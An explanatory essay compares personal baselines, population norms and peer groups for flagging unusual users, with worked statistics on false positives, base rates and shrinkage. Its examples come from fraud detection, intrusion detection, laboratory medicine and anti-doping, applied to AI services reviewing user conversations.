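# Personal baselines and population norms in detecting unusual user behaviour

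## Comparing a user with themselves or with everyone else

Personal baselines and population norms are two standards for judging whether a user's behaviour is unusual. A personal baseline describes what is usual for one user, based on that user's past behaviour. A population norm describes what is usual across all the users of a service. Banks use both to look for stolen cards, and security staff use both to look for intruders on a network. The companies that run AI assistants have a similar problem, but they look at conversations instead of payments, to find the few users among very many who want help hurting someone.

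OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that scan what ChatGPT users write and do, and flag accounts and conversations that may break the company's rules. Some of these tools are classifiers, programs that assign a text or an account to a category, often using a numerical score. Trained staff then review the flagged material, along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI does not specify what would make such a pattern stand out, and there is more than one possible standard.

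In a simplified example, a service's classifier reads each user's messages every week and produces one concern score for how worrying they look. The service then has to decide which users to flag for restriction or human review. If a user who normally scores 8 scores 50 this week, something has changed. A score of 50 is ordinary for a user who has scored about that every week for two years, though that user may be rather unusual compared with other users.

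The usual way to put a number on this is a deviation score, which gives the distance between an observation and a baseline in standard deviations:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is this week's concern score, m is the mean of the baseline scores, and s is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. The result is a personal deviation if m and s come from the user's own earlier weeks, and a population deviation if they come from the weekly scores of all users. A service can also calculate m and s from a peer group, a subset of users it judges to be similar, such as people in the same job.

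### A worked example

Suppose the mean concern score across all users and weeks is 20. Users' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 12 (between-person variation), and each user's weekly scores vary around that user's own average with a standard deviation of 5 (within-person variation). If the two are independent, their variances add, so all the weekly scores together have a variance of 12² + 5² = 169 and a standard deviation of 13. The population comparison therefore divides by 13 and the personal comparison by 5.

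Suppose one user is a toxicologist who asks about lethal doses and antidotes all day and averages 50. A second user averages 8 but scores 28 this week. A third has asked for help poisoning people ever since opening the account, and also averages 50.

| User | Usual weekly score | This week | Population deviation | Personal deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologist | 50 | 50 | 2.3 | 0 |
| User whose score jumps | 8 | 28 | 0.6 | 4 |
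| User who has always made harmful requests | 50 | 50 | 2.3 | 0 |

A service that relies on the population norm will tend to flag the toxicologist, who is harmless, so the flag is a false positive. It will not flag the user whose score jumped from 8 to 28, because 28 is an ordinary score for people in general. If that user has begun planning to hurt someone, the missing flag is a false negative, but the jump could equally come from starting to write a detective novel. A service that uses personal baselines will flag this user and not the toxicologist.

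In the last row of the table, the poisoner and the toxicologist have the same numbers in every column, so no threshold on either deviation can separate them. Any other formula that uses only the history of concern scores would also fail, because it must give the same result for identical histories. Separating them requires something else, such as the content of the messages, proof of a job, or a human reader.

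Using both baselines at once doesn't help either, at least for this pair. Combining them is common practice. The textbook chapter *Descriptive Analytics for Fraud Detection* defines the norm as the behaviour of the average customer at one moment, of one customer over a period, or a combination of the two. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, which documents a security product for organisations, includes a sample search for failed sign-ins from a country that is both new to the user and uncommon among their peers. With a threshold of 2, the service flags nobody in the table if it requires behaviour to be unusual against both baselines, and flags all three if either is enough.

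The two comparisons also distribute their mistakes very differently among users, even when they make the same number. Suppose scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and the service sets each threshold at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so that it flags 1% of all weekly scores. With personal baselines, every user with stable habits is equally likely to be flagged, roughly once every two years. With the population norm, the threshold is a score of just over 50. The toxicologist crosses it in 48% of weeks, around 25 times a year. A user who averages 20 would need a week six of their own standard deviations above that average to cross it, which in practice never happens. About one user in twenty has an average above 40, and those users receive about 96% of the flags. If most of them are toxicologists, crime writers and emergency doctors, the population norm repeatedly flags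 the same harmless people.

In these invented figures, most of the variation (144 parts in 169, or 85%) is between people. The same seems to be true of real use of AI assistants, at least in its broad features. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot through six months of 2024. Users' messages became 6–10% more complex over their time with the assistant. The corresponding changes in the user population as a whole were about three times as large, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large. Heavy users already behaved differently from light ones early on, so practice does not explain the gap. Hicke and Tomlinson measured features such as sentence length, the purpose of a conversation and whether the user completed a task, but not how worrying the messages were. They also compared slow trends,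 whereas the example concerns scatter from week to week. Their results therefore support the example's assumption that people differ more from each other than from themselves, but provide little evidence about the exact ratio of 12 to 5.

They found that the population changed mainly because new users differed from earlier ones, while individuals mostly kept their habits. A population norm can therefore shift even when a given user's behaviour has not changed.

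### Peer groups

The toxicologist's population deviation can mislead because it is based on users in general, and a score of 50 may be ordinary among toxicologists. Comparing the toxicologist with a peer group is meant to fix this, and how well it works depends on how the service picks the peers.

One way to choose a peer group is by behaviour. In *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*, Weston, Hand and colleagues (2008) group each credit card account with others that have behaved similarly, and flag the account if it later departs sharply from the group. A shared change, such as everybody spending more in December, affects the group as well as the account, whereas a purely personal baseline would register it as a departure. But Weston and colleagues also point out that fraud can contaminate the peer group, and that some accounts have no peer group good enough to be useful.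 Contamination is a serious problem for the concern scores, because accounts that behave like the poisoner's would include the toxicologist's and probably those of other poisoners, which would make the poisoner look normal.

The other method is to pick peers by role, using information other than the behaviour being examined. Microsoft ranks up to twenty of a user's closest peers by the security groups and mailing lists they share, giving more weight to smaller groups. A poisoner employed as an accountant would then stand out from other accountants. This works because an employer keeps a directory of who does what. A public chat service mostly has only what users write about themselves, so a poisoner can claim to be a toxicologist and be compared with toxicologists instead.

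In *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026) compare users with their peers because a baseline shows what is normal for one user but not whether that normal is itself unusual. Their scheme for monitoring logins keeps a baseline for each user and each job category, and adds a peer deviation of the same form as z above. The peer deviation uses the median instead of the mean, and a median-based measure of spread instead of the standard deviation, because a few extremely active users can inflate the mean and standard deviation until nobody looks extreme. The reasoning is sound, but in their own trial the detector did slightly worse than two simpler methods.

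### Denning's model

Security researchers first wanted to define what was normal for each user so they could catch people using somebody else's account. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) traces the field to a technical report that James P. Anderson wrote about nineteen years earlier. Anderson argued that these masqueraders should be detectable in the computer's logs through work at odd hours, abnormal frequency of use, or unfamiliar patterns of access to programs and data.

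Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned this into a general design. It starts from the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in a system's audit records, the running log of who did what. The design centres on the activity profile, which describes how a subject, or a set of subjects, normally behaves towards an object such as a file or a program. A profile can therefore cover either one person or a group.

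Denning listed several statistical tests that could be applied to a profile. The one closest to the deviation score uses the mean and standard deviation of past observations and treats a new observation as abnormal if it lies more than d standard deviations from the mean. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/d² of observations lie that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution. For d = 4, the deviation of the user who jumped from 8 to 28, that is at most one observation in sixteen. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true figure is about one in 16,000. How unusual a deviation of 4 is therefore depends heavily on the shape of the tails, and a service seldom has enough weeks of data from one user to know that shape. Denning saw two advantages in the test: nobody has to decide in advance what normal activity looks like, and what counts as normal can differ greatly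 between users.

For new users, Denning proposed that the system create profiles automatically from templates, for example when someone first uses an object. The interval around the mean starts out wide, so that the system tolerates more variety while it gathers data, and narrows as observations come in. Denning recognised that someone could behave unusually from the start as a cover, and that their personal profile would then treat that behaviour as normal. This is the case in the third row of the table. Denning suggested comparing such users with other people as well, though that comparison would again flag the toxicologist along with the poisoner.

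Denning also noted that unusual use might come from an intruder, from a change in the software, or from a user who has taken on new tasks, learned new skills or made typing mistakes.

SRI later built systems of this kind. *The NIDES Statistical Component* (Javitz and Valdes, 1994) describes the statistics of one, which compared a user's last few hundred log entries with a long-term profile. Under the recommended settings, older data lost half their weight every 30 days. Javitz and Valdes required a separate profile for every user because they judged that people's behaviour varies too much for a coarser profile to discriminate well. They thought a group profile could be enough where job descriptions are strict and everyone in a job uses the computer in essentially the same way.

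In an example from Javitz and Valdes, a user who suddenly opens unfamiliar directories triggers a warning, even if they have every right to open them. But there is no warning for a user who routinely exploits an operating system flaw to gain full control of the machine, because that is normal for them. Javitz and Valdes accepted this gap because the statistics were only the last line of defence. A separate component applied rules for known violations to every user, whatever their history. An AI service could similarly respond to a plainly harmful request on its content alone, and use baselines to catch what the rules miss.

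Without a stock of real intrusions to test on, they ran one user's ordinary records through another user's profile and counted how often the system raised an alarm. This tests whether the system can tell two people apart, which is the right test for a stolen password and nearly the right one for a stolen bank card. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, mention customers who keep one card for petrol and another for the supermarket, so an ordinary purchase on the wrong card can be a useful warning. In these cases the harm begins when someone else takes over the account, which is the change a personal baseline detects. With an AI assistant, the person of concern is often the account's rightful owner, whose habits need not change before they do harm.

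### From unusual to harmful

A deviation score measures how unusual a user is, but the service wants to know how likely the user is to be dangerous. That likelihood also depends on how rare dangerous users are.

Suppose 1 user in 10,000 is a real risk, and a detector catches 90% of those users while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 90 of the 100 real risks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless users. So only 90 of the 10,089 flagged users, or about 0.9%, are real risks.

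Bayes' theorem gives the same result and shows how much a flag changes the odds. Before the flag, the odds that a given user is a real risk are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the rate at which the detector flags real risks divided by the rate at which it flags harmless users, here 90% / 1% = 90. The new odds are about 1 to 111, which is still low because so few users are real risks. When the detector uses a personal baseline, a poisoner with steady habits crosses the threshold in 1% of weeks, exactly as often as a harmless user does. The ratio is then 1, so a flag gives no information about whether the user is a risk.

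Even if the detector found all 100 real risks, they would still make up just under 1% of flagged users. That share depends mainly on the false positive rate. For half the flagged users to be real risks, with detection still at 90%, the detector could wrongly flag only about 9 in every 100,000 harmless users.

People tend to get this calculation badly wrong when they do it by intuition, an error called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson's second example is a small computer installation that produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. If the system detects all 20 and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless entry in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it raises a false alarm on 1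 in 1,000, only about 2% are. Bolton and Hand give a less extreme example from banking, in which 1 record in 1,000 is fraudulent and the system correctly classifies 99% of both fraudulent and legitimate records. About 9 of every 100 records it flags are fraudulent.

How accurate a detector appears depends on whether one counts log entries, weeks or people. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* counts users and describes the same difficulty: hackers are such a small share of users that someone flagged by even a good system may be no more likely to be a hacker than a normal user. Javitz and Valdes also distinguish the share of a normal user's records that raise a false alarm from the chance that a normal user raises at least one in a day. The gap between such figures grows over time. If the detector above ran every week, and its errors fell on harmless users independently,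 as they roughly would with personal baselines, 41% of harmless users would be flagged at least once in a year. With a population norm, far fewer people would ever be flagged, but the toxicologist would be flagged every other week.

Flags can still help investigators decide where to look first. Bolton and Hand treat the output of such systems as a suspicion score. They suggest looking at the accounts with the highest scores and at those whose scores have suddenly risen, which amounts to using both a population norm and a personal baseline. They add that statistical analysis alone can seldom establish fraud. Microsoft gives a similar caution about anomalies in its own field, and OpenAI says it has people review what its tools flag because automated signals have limits.

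At the rates above, however, staff would have to read the conversations of about 112 people to find one real risk, and a stranger would read what the other 111 wrote in private. Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, including the true ones.

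## What statistical theory says about when each comparison works

A service can reduce false alarms by raising its threshold, but it will then miss more of the users it is looking for. How many it misses depends on how much harmless variation the threshold has to exceed, which differs between personal baselines and population norms.

### Two sources of variation

A user's weekly concern score can be far from the population mean because the user is unusual or because the week was unusual for them. A service that uses the population norm has to set its threshold high enough that neither cause often pushes a score past it. A service that uses a personal baseline first subtracts the user's own average. This removes the differences between users, so the threshold only has to allow for that user's week-to-week variation.

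In the example of the toxicologist and the poisoner, the standard deviations were 12 between people, 5 within each person and 13 in total. With the same 1% thresholds, 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, suppose that one user's scores now rise by 15 points. The chance that the service catches the rise in any one week is

Φ(15 / s − 2.33)

where s is the standard deviation for that comparison and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. Against a personal baseline, 15 points is three standard deviations and the chance is 75%. Against the population norm it is only 1.15 standard deviations and the chance is 12%.

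The 12% is an average over very different users. The population norm mostly catches rises in people who were already close to the threshold of 50. Someone who goes from 20 to 35 has about a 0.1% chance of crossing it in a given week, while someone who goes from 35 to 50 has a 48% chance.

The personal baseline does so well here because users in the example differ a lot from each other. Its advantage nearly disappears if we swap the two standard deviations, so that it is 5 for users' averages and 12 for each user's weekly values. The personal baseline then detects the same rise only 14% of the time, while the population norm still detects it 12% of the time because the total standard deviation is still 13.

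These figures also assume that the service knows the user's true average, but it has to estimate that average from earlier weeks. Coşkun, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem with blood tests in *Personalized Reference Intervals in Laboratory Medicine*. If the within-person spread is already known from other people, using an average of n earlier results widens the range treated as normal by a factor of √(1 + 1/n). The factor is 1.41 for one earlier result, 1.15 for three and 1.05 for ten, so they found little benefit in using more than three. In the original example, the chance of catching the rise is 42% with one earlier week and 61% with three.

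It follows that the personal baseline catches more than the population norm once the number of earlier weeks exceeds the square of the ratio of the within-person standard deviation to the between-person one. In the original example this threshold is 0.17, so one week is enough. With the two standard deviations swapped, it is 5.8, and the service would do slightly better with the population norm for the first five weeks.

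### The index of individuality

The ratio in that rule is called the index of individuality in clinical chemistry, where doctors can compare a blood test either with a range for healthy people in general or with the patient's earlier results. It is the within-person variation, including measurement error, divided by the between-person variation. Chemists usually express both as percentages of the mean. Eugene Harris introduced the index in 1974, according to *The index of individuality is often a misinterpreted quantity characteristic* (1999).

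Population ranges are usually considered of little use for a test with an index below 0.6 and more useful for one with an index above 1.4. A low index therefore means high individuality, which is easy to get backwards. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* warns that current veterinary guidance inverts the ratio for this reason.

The original example has an index of 0.42, below the lower cut-off, and the swapped one has an index of 2.4, above the upper cut-off. Detection rates change gradually across the cut-offs. If the total standard deviation stays at 13, comparison with a known personal baseline detects the 15-point rise 47% of the time at an index of 0.6 and 18% of the time at 1.4. Comparison with the population norm detects it 12% of the time in both cases.

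Fraser's *Biological Variation Data for setting Quality Specifications* gives an example of a blood test of each kind. For each test, four healthy people gave six daily samples each. Their readings for creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to check the kidneys, were 80–86, 91–97, 120–130 and 138–146 micromoles per litre, with no overlap between people. A reading of 95 would be a large change for the first person but ordinary for the second. For serum iron, the four ranges were 8–22, 9–27, 11–27 and 10–25, so knowing whose blood was tested would barely help a doctor predict the reading. The creatinine figures give an index of about 0.1, though any index based on only four people is rough. The differences between the four average iron levels are no larger than chance would produce.

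Most blood tests seem more like creatinine. Coşkun, Sandberg and colleagues took weekly samples from 41 healthy adults for five weeks (*Personalized and Population-Based Reference Intervals for 48 Common Clinical Chemistry and Hematology Measurands*, 2023). Of the 48 tests, only glucose had an index above 1 (1.17). Eight were between 0.6 and 1, and the rest were below 0.6.

The index for a concern score can't be inferred from this, because no organ regulates such a score. But a service could estimate it from its own logs, as Fraser describes for blood, by taking repeated measurements from a modest number of people and separating the variance within each person from the variance between people. The index may well differ from one score to another. A score that mostly reflects someone's job could be very individual, and one that reflects their mood much less so.

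The 1999 paper disputes part of the usual rule. It finds that, for a single test and a change of a given size, a population range picks out the same number of people whatever the index. In the example, too, the population norm catches 12% even if the two standard deviations are swapped. The index matters when somebody repeats the test to check a suspicious result. If the index is low, the second result will be close to the first and add no information. If it is high, a repeat removes some false positives, along with some true ones.

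This affects a service that waits for a second bad week before acting. In the original example, a harmless user who crosses the population threshold this week has about a 45% chance of crossing it again next week. With the standard deviations swapped, the chance is under 3%. So where people differ a lot, waiting for a second week least protects the harmless users whom the population norm wrongly flags most often.

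### The athlete biological passport

Anti-doping authorities have moved from population norms to personal baselines. Athletes who inject erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that stimulates production of red blood cells, raise their level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) describes the fixed upper limits that came first: 175 grams of haemoglobin per litre for men and 150 for women, with similar limits for haematocrit, the share of the blood that consists of red cells. Dopers could adjust their doses to stay just below the limits, while some clean athletes were naturally above them. The haematocrit limit for men was 50%, but about 10% of elite male rowers have a natural level above 51%, compared with about 4% of men who are not athletes.

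Steroid testing had a related problem. Testers treated a ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone above 4 as suspicious, but a common gene variant lowers the ratio considerably. In a study that Dragčević and colleagues cite, 80% of Asian athletes and 7% of white athletes had two copies of the variant. Someone who starts well below the limit can take more testosterone without crossing it.

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009. An athlete's first blood sample has to fall within limits based on population data and adjusted for sex, age, ethnic origin, type of sport and time at altitude. After each sample, a Bayesian model calculates new limits for that athlete. It starts with what is known about how much readings differ between athletes and how much they fluctuate within one athlete, then gives more weight to the athlete's own readings as they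 accumulate.

Sottas, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *The Athlete Biological Passport*, show the record of an elite cyclist whose haemoglobin limits narrowed from 124–172 to 121–150 after nine tests. A reading of 160 would have been acceptable at the start but abnormal by the end. The record contained many abnormal results, and the cyclist was later convicted of using a form of EPO. They point out that most such markers vary much more between people than within one person, which is why the limits can narrow this much.

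According to *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables*, the software flags either a single reading outside personal limits that a clean athlete would break at most 1 time in 100, or a run of two to five readings that would occur by chance at most 1 time in 1,000. Both rules apply to haemoglobin and to a second score, which combines haemoglobin with the proportion of young red cells. Before any accusation, three experts look for other explanations, such as illness, a blood donation or a training camp in the mountains.

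The best test of the method among these sources is a blinded trial by Heuberger, van Eenoo and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*. They gave trained cyclists weekly injections of EPO or a placebo for eight weeks. Two evaluators then judged the blood profiles of 47 of the cyclists without knowing who had received EPO. The method identified 21 of the 23 riders on EPO (91%) and wrongly flagged at most one of the 24 on placebo. WADA did not make its software available, so the researchers built a simpler version in a spreadsheet, with limits centred on the plain average of the population mean and the rider's earlier readings.

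These are good results, but the trial suited a personal baseline. Every rider gave blood before the first injection and so began with a clean baseline, unlike a user who has made harmful requests since opening the account. The trial also compared the passport with urine tests, not with population limits. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* states that the passport makes fewer errors of both kinds than population norms, but that it is weak against very small doses of EPO.

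Evidence from actual use is harder to interpret. *Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports more than 180 rule violations since 2009, but nobody knows how many dopers went undetected. The same paper lists outside influences on the blood as one of the main limitations, while *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport*, a review of those influences, calls the method "rather robust".

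Repeated testing against personal limits makes at least one false alarm more likely. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* defends an athlete in a disputed case who had 43 valid haemoglobin readings over more than seven years. Two fell outside the personal limits, and none came close to leaving the population range. One of the two followed a legal blood donation, and the authorities later dropped it. The paper offers physiological explanations for the remaining abnormal results. If each reading has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a clean athlete tested 43 times has a 35% chance of at least one. This doesn't settle the case, but it is a good reason to have experts review the whole record.

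The comparison with doping is also limited. Sottas and colleagues argue that, under proper test conditions, a departure from an athlete's healthy state can only mean doping or a medical problem, and the authorities want to know about both. But a chat user's concern score can jump for many innocent reasons, with no obvious limit to what they might be.

### Who is misjudged

The same arithmetic gives the share of weeks in which each kind of user receives a flag. The table below uses the original example, with a population threshold of 50.2. The personal threshold is 11.6 points above the user's old average, because the service assumes a within-person standard deviation of 5 for every user and has not yet updated the baseline.

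| User | Old average | Average now | Weeks with a flag, population norm | Weeks with a flag, personal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, ordinary and steady | 20 | 20 | almost none | 1% |
| Harmless, unusual work | 45 | 45 | 15% | 1% |
| Harmless, has just changed jobs | 20 | 35 | 0.1% | 75% |
| Harmless, erratic (standard deviation of 10) | 20 | 20 | 0.1% | 12% |
| Harmful from the start | 35 | 35 | 0.1% | 1% |
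| Has just become harmful | 20 | 35 | 0.1% | 75% |

The population norm flags the user with unusual work about eight times a year, and the user can do little to prevent this except stop doing the work or do it elsewhere.

Personal baselines misjudge people whose lives change. A user who has changed jobs and one who has become harmful have the same figures in every column of the table, including the 75% detection rate calculated earlier. That rate is the chance of noticing a change, whether or not the change is harmful. A better personal baseline raises it equally for harmful and harmless changes. If a hundred users take up toxicology or crime fiction for every one who starts planning a poisoning, and their scores rise by the same amount, about 100 of every 101 flags for a real rise will be for harmless people.

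Erratic users get about six false flags a year because their ordinary weeks vary twice as much as the service assumes. Using each user's own standard deviation brings an erratic user's false-flag rate back to 1%, but a rise of 15 points is then only one and a half standard deviations, and the service catches it 20% of the time instead of 75%.

Measuring one person's variation also takes a lot of data. When Coşkun and colleagues calculated ranges from each person's own scatter, about half of the participants had a personal range wider than the population's on five or more of the 48 tests. For glucose, 15 of 35 people had a wider range than the population's, but none did when the calculation used the group's average within-person variation. Some of those 15 may really have had erratic glucose, but calculating a range from one person's scatter also widens it when there are few samples. To cover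 95% of results, the standard deviation is multiplied by 2.78 when there are five samples, compared with 1.96 when the true standard deviation is known.

The population norm would catch the user who was harmful from the start only if their requests also scored high. When their scores average 35, the population norm does even worse than the personal baseline, whose 1% detection rate is due to chance.

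### What a peer group changes

A peer group removes only some of the between-person variation. Suppose occupation accounts for 108 of the between-person variance of 144 in the example. The other 36 comes from differences between people in the same job, and each person's weekly scatter adds 25. The standard deviation for the peer comparison is then √(36 + 25), or 7.8, and the service catches a 15-point rise 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the population norm and 75% for a known personal baseline. If occupation had nothing to do with the score, the peer group would be no better than the population norm.

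The threshold is now about 18 points above the average for the job. If toxicologists average 50, their threshold is 68, and the typical toxicologist is practically never flagged. If accountants average 15, their threshold is 33. An accountant who writes crime novels in the evenings and averages 45 would be flagged in 99% of weeks, up from 15% under the population norm. An accountant with the same average who was planning a poisoning would be flagged just as often, as intended. But the false positives have shifted from people in unusual jobs, such as toxicologists, to people like the novelist, whose behaviour is unusual for their job.

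A higher threshold for a group reduces false alarms about its honest members, but it also makes dishonest members harder to detect. A poisoner who works as a toxicologist and averages 60 would cross the population threshold in 97% of weeks, but the toxicologists' threshold in only 5%.

Putting someone in the wrong group is worse than using no group. If the service classified a toxicologist as an accountant, it would flag them almost every week. A group that is too broad does less harm, because its norm is closer to the population norm.

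Thresholds set from small groups are unreliable. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* (Coskun, 2024) gives a standard requirement of more than 120 healthy people for a population range in medicine, and recommends that the uncertainty in each limit should not exceed a fifth of the range. A group of about 60 can miss that target by a wide margin. Coşkun and colleagues used data from 63 men to estimate an upper limit for creatine kinase, an enzyme found in muscle. They got 265 units per litre, with a 90% confidence interval from 208 to 349, which is more than half the width of the whole range. Levels of this enzyme are very uneven between people, and concern scores may well be too.

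With one score from each peer, the threshold in the example has a standard error of about 1.4 points for 120 peers and about 5 points for ten. An accountant who averages 25 should be flagged in 5% of weeks, but if the threshold is 5 points too low, this rises to 26%. The same error raises the flag rate for everyone else in the group, since they share the threshold.

Each split into narrower groups leaves less variation between the members but also fewer members to estimate it from. Coşkun and colleagues made separate ranges for men and women only for the seven tests where the two averages differed by more than a quarter of the range.

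The passport needs its peer groups mainly at the start. Its limits are based first on an athlete's sex, age and origin, then increasingly on the athlete's own readings. Sottas and colleagues note that their steroid model does not need data on whether an athlete carries the gene variant that lowers the testosterone ratio, because it can infer this from the ratios themselves. A service could similarly correct a wrongly assigned peer group by letting the user's own history outweigh it, though this would also benefit a user who has been harmful all along.

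## New users, shared accounts and changing habits in theory

A user's own history can outweigh a group norm only if there is enough of it, one person produced it, and it still describes how that person behaves. New users have no history, families share accounts, and people change jobs and hobbies. Statisticians have a standard remedy for each problem, but every remedy makes the service worse at something else.

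### New users

Engineers call the period before a user has enough history for a personal baseline the cold start. One approach is to wait. Cisco's *Introduction to Traffic Profiles*, which documents a tool for spotting abnormal network traffic, describes a learning period before detection begins and recommends at least 100 data points. The tool takes a reading every five minutes by default, so it collects 100 in a little over eight hours. A service with one concern score per user per week would need almost two years, and it could not use the baseline to spot dangerous users until then.

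The usual alternative is shrinkage, which blends a user's own average with the population average and gives the user's own data more weight as they accumulate. The right weight can be derived in a few lines. Let n be the number of weeks of history, B the between-person variance and W the within-person variance. The average of n weekly scores misses the user's true long-run average by an error with variance W/n. The population average misses it by an error with variance B, because users' true averages vary by that much around it. If the service gives weight w to the user's own average and 1 − w to the population's, the variance of the combined error is

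w²W/n + (1 − w)²B

and this is smallest when

w = nB / (nB + W)

The variance that remains is BW/(nB + W). Next week's score will also vary around the user's true average with variance W, so the standard deviation to use for that score is the square root of W + BW/(nB + W).

In the running example, B is 144 and W is 25. The table shows how quickly a baseline forms if the service flags scores more than two standard deviations above its estimate. The last column is for a user who averaged 8 in earlier weeks and now scores 28.

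| Weeks of history | Weight on user's own average | Standard deviation for next week | Chance of flagging the toxicologist | Deviation score for the jump from 8 to 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 13 | 79% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 85% | 6.8 | 8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 96% | 5.6 | 4% | 3.5 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 5 | 2% | 4 |

In week one, the toxicologist is judged only against the population norm. The threshold is 20 + 2 × 13 = 46, and the toxicologist's scores, which average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, exceed it 79% of the time. A week later, the chance of exceeding the threshold has dropped to 8%. People who use a service without logging in are always judged against the population norm.

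The poisoner who averages 50 has the same chances, so with shrinkage the service's one good opportunity to catch this user comes in the first week. After that, the poisoner's own scores dominate the baseline.

The service could try to prevent this by leaving flagged weeks out of the baseline. But then the toxicologist would wait nearly five weeks, on average, for the first week that counted towards the baseline, and that week would be unusually quiet, with a score of about 43.

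Insurers developed this kind of weighting long ago to decide how far a customer's own claims should affect the premium. The textbook chapter *Credibility* traces the idea to a 1918 paper by Whitney, who thought fairness to the policyholder required weighing individual against collective experience. It credits Bühlmann with a satisfactory solution in the late 1960s. Another textbook chapter, *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, writes the weight as n/(n + K), where K is W/B. A user's own history therefore gets half the weight after K weeks.

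K is the square of the index of individuality, so if we swap the two standard deviations, a user's history becomes informative much more slowly. Four weeks of history then reduce the standard deviation for the next score only from 13 to 12.6.

Shrinkage also matters more in the swapped case. When a service has seen only one score, shrinkage reduces the standard deviation for the next score from 17 to 12.9, compared with 7.1 to 6.8 in the original example. *Hierarchical Modeling and Shrinkage for User Session Length Prediction in Media Streaming* (2018) uses the same formula to predict how long people will listen or watch. It notes that shrinkage is still needed with a huge number of users if each has only a few sessions.

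A real system also has to estimate B and W. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* estimates W as the average of the users' sample variances. It estimates B by taking the variance of the users' averages and subtracting W/n to remove the variation due to chance.

The estimate of B can be negative. In one of the chapter's exercises, one policyholder makes 3, 0 and 0 claims over three years, and another makes 3, 0 and 3. Their averages are 1 and 2, which have a variance of 0.5. Each policyholder's own claims have a variance of 3, so subtracting 3/3 = 1 from 0.5 gives a B of −0.5, which is impossible for a variance. This is unlikely in a service with millions of users, but it could easily happen in a small peer group.

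### Exceptional users

The formula minimises the average error over all users, which can make predictions worse for unusual ones. In the classic demonstration, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used 18 baseball players' batting averages from their first 45 attempts to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The differences between players were small compared with the effect of luck over 45 attempts, so each player's own record got only 21% of the weight. Shrinkage cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.5 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

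One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter whom Efron and Morris had included as a hard case. Clemente began with an average of .400, and shrinkage reduced the prediction to .290. He hit .346 for the rest of the season.

Efron and Morris therefore also tried limiting how far shrinkage could move any estimate away from the player's own record. With one such limit, the prediction for Clemente rose to .351, very close to what he went on to hit. The same limit worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, who began at .178 and then hit .316. Munson's poor start was mostly bad luck, and full shrinkage had corrected more of it.

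Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, trace the problem partly to the assumption that people's true averages follow a normal distribution, which makes the formula pull everyone towards the mean by the same proportion, however far out they are. They replace the normal distribution with heavier-tailed ones, which make extreme averages more plausible. Estimates near the middle hardly change, but the model pulls someone like Clemente towards the mean much less.

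After one week, ordinary shrinkage leaves the estimate of the toxicologist's average about 4.4 points too low, so their chance of a flag is still 8%. Heavier tails would reduce the error as much for the poisoner as for the toxicologist, but they can't help in the first week, when the service has no scores.

A peer group can help then, because a service that starts from the norm for toxicologists will hardly ever flag a typical toxicologist. *Models to estimate biological variation components and interpretation of serial results* describes medical models that start from the norm for a patient's own group, as the athlete passport does. In the example, though, knowing the occupation only lowers the standard deviation to 7.8, whereas one week of the user's own scores lowers it to 6.8. Using both lowers it to 6.3.

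A service that doesn't know its users' occupations can look for similarities in their behaviour. *Temporal anomaly detection* (2017) places each new user among existing ones according to what they access, and uses that position to predict what they will access. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022) applies a hierarchical peer-group model to computer logins and reports that the number of alerts depends strongly on how users are grouped. Groups based on behaviour performed well without staff records. But the data had no labels for real attacks, so a lower alert rate could mean fewer false alarms or more missed intruders.

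### Shared accounts

A personal baseline describes an account, which more than one person may be using. Lane and Brodley (1998), in *Temporal Sequence Learning and Data Reduction for Anomaly Detection*, built profiles from the commands people typed. They assume that the recorded history comes from the user in the profile, setting aside the question of whether it does, which they call critical.

Suppose a parent averages 10 and their daughter, a pharmacy student, averages 40. They use the same account in alternate weeks, and each has the usual weekly standard deviation of 5. The account's mean is 25. Each person's average is 15 points from that mean, so the account's variance is 5² + 15² = 250 and its standard deviation is 15.8.

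If the parent's score jumps to 30, the deviation is 4 on the parent's own baseline but only (30 − 25) / 15.8, or 0.3, on the account's baseline. A score of 25 would look normal on the account's baseline, with a deviation of zero, although it is three standard deviations from what is usual for either user.

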